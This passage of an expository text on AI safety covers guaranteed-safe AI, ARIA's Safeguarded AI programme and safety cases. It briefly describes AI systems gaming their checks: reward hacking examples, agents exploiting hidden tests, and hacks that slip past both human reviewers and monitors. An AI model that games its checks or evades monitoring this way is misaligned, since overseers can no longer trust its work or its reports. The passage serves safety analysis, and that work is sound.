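Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose making such guarantees the basis of AI safety. The group includes Joar Skalse, who helped to formalise hackability, and Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
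- A verification tool proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

Proposals for guaranteed safety extend the form of guarantee used for robot controllers to a much larger environment. The world model has to include every possible future effect that matters to the specification and should over-approximate these effects where feasible.

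Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case for guaranteed safety with the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. They compare this with early bridge building. About 25 percent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports the use of theory, but policies differ from bridges because training can adapt a policy to the method used to check it.

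"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, which means having no world model, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world. A black-box simulator trained on data is at level 1, and models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3. Specifications are ranked from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything that people want in every context. A level 4 specification is a logical formula that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts, so a policy might exploit errors in those networks as it would exploit errors in any learned checker.

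One requirement that bears directly on reward hacking is that a system must be able to satisfy its specification completely, at which point the pressure to optimise stops. This removes the incentive to collect points forever, as the CoastRunners boat did. It doesn't help if the specification is wrong. The robot in the maze, for example, satisfied its formula completely by blocking the other robot.

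### The objection from complexity

The most obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Like the earlier bound for imperfect environment models, this one shrinks as the number of steps grows. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the bound is below 0.01 percent for 10,000 steps, so the guarantee for a long task is valid but may be too weak to be useful.

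They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. However, a proof has to cover every course of events the specification rules out, while a plan has to be right about only one. A single wrong transition can make an environment model exploitable, even if the model is good enough for most plans.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes these explicit. This is an advantage, because other people can then examine them. But testing in the real environment doesn't require a written description of it, so the two approaches depend on different assumptions.

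Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to prove an agent's actions safe. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physical laws alone. They suggest handling people, who are even harder to model, by allowing each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. A narrow set may omit something a person actually does, but widening it to prevent this would leave very few actions provably safe.

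The specification raises a similar difficulty, because proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice requires defining harm and modeling the consequences of the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues note that designers can often find proxies for such concepts. A proof about a proxy for harm has the same weakness as a proxy reward, since the chatbot could satisfy the proxy and still give harmful advice.

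### Proving the output or a component instead

The proposal is more practical if the proof covers an AI's output rather than the AI itself. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this, and their guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand the system that produced the output. A gatekeeper would let an output through only if it came with a valid proof. The gatekeeper is similar to a shield, but it can check a whole program or plan.

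A language model with billions of parameters could design a spacecraft controller with 40 ReLUs. Engineers would verify the small controller, as Mandal and colleagues did, and wouldn't need to analyze the language model's attention layers or memory. This works for outputs whose consequences engineers can model, but not for an agent's email to a stranger, whose consequences they can't.

Generated code suits this approach well, because a program's behaviour is easier to describe than the world's. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argues that feedback from a trusted proof checker is much harder to hack than feedback from tests, because a proof covers all cases. A program that only returns the expected answers for three tests would fail the proof check. But the program for Cowbell Packing that always returned zero came with a valid proof, so this advantage depends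 on the contract.

Engineers can also prove properties of the software around an agent. A proof that a sandbox never exposes the hidden tests would rule out some of the cheating that METR saw. The proof would hold whatever the agent tried, as long as the hardware and the rest of the system behaved as assumed. The agent could still use a forbidden strategy inside the sandbox.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

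The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest test of these ideas described here, the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple used to direct. The programme's original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

In late 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explained that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, the current director, Ammann, reports that £18 million moved from specialised AI to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on verified software,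 hardware and control systems, with cybersecurity first, and is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. They could make it harder for agents to exploit bugs, but they don't aim to prove that an agent pursues the intended task.

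Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme therefore also funds ways to show reviewers hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. Another aim is to monitor whether observations during deployment still fit the environment model. This could reveal that an agent has found a gap in the model, though perhaps only after the agent has begun to exploit it.

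### Safety cases

Developers who can't prove that a whole agent is safe can still make a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case can combine proofs, tests, monitoring and limits on what the agent may do. Dalrymple and colleagues also call for safety cases, but they want them to include quantitative guarantees and doubt that tests alone can support high confidence.

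Suppose a coding agent runs in a sandbox that engineers have proved secure. Reviewers check 3,000 randomly sampled runs and find no hacks. If they recognise every hack, this bounds the hack rate at about one in 1,000. In a separate test, a monitor catches 99 percent of hacks. If the monitor is equally likely to miss every kind of hack, at most about one run in 100,000 contains a hack that it misses.

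Engineers use the same multiplication for redundant parts in fault trees, which trace how component failures combine into a system failure. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that it requires the failures to be independent. Independence is doubtful for reward hacking. If training has favoured hacks that look like honest work, the reviewers and the monitor may miss the same ones. The monitor then provides no extra protection against those hacks, and the reviewers' bound of one in 1,000 is no longer valid.

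After the main measurement failed in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities to judge that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. This inference is reasonable, but it depends partly on figures from the company under assessment. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

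An outsider with the network, the specification and a sound proof checker can confirm a proof, so it requires less trust in the developer. Ammann notes that a regulator would still need good reason to believe the proof is about the system actually in use. Developers might also want to keep the weights secret, so her programme is looking for proof certificates that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive information.
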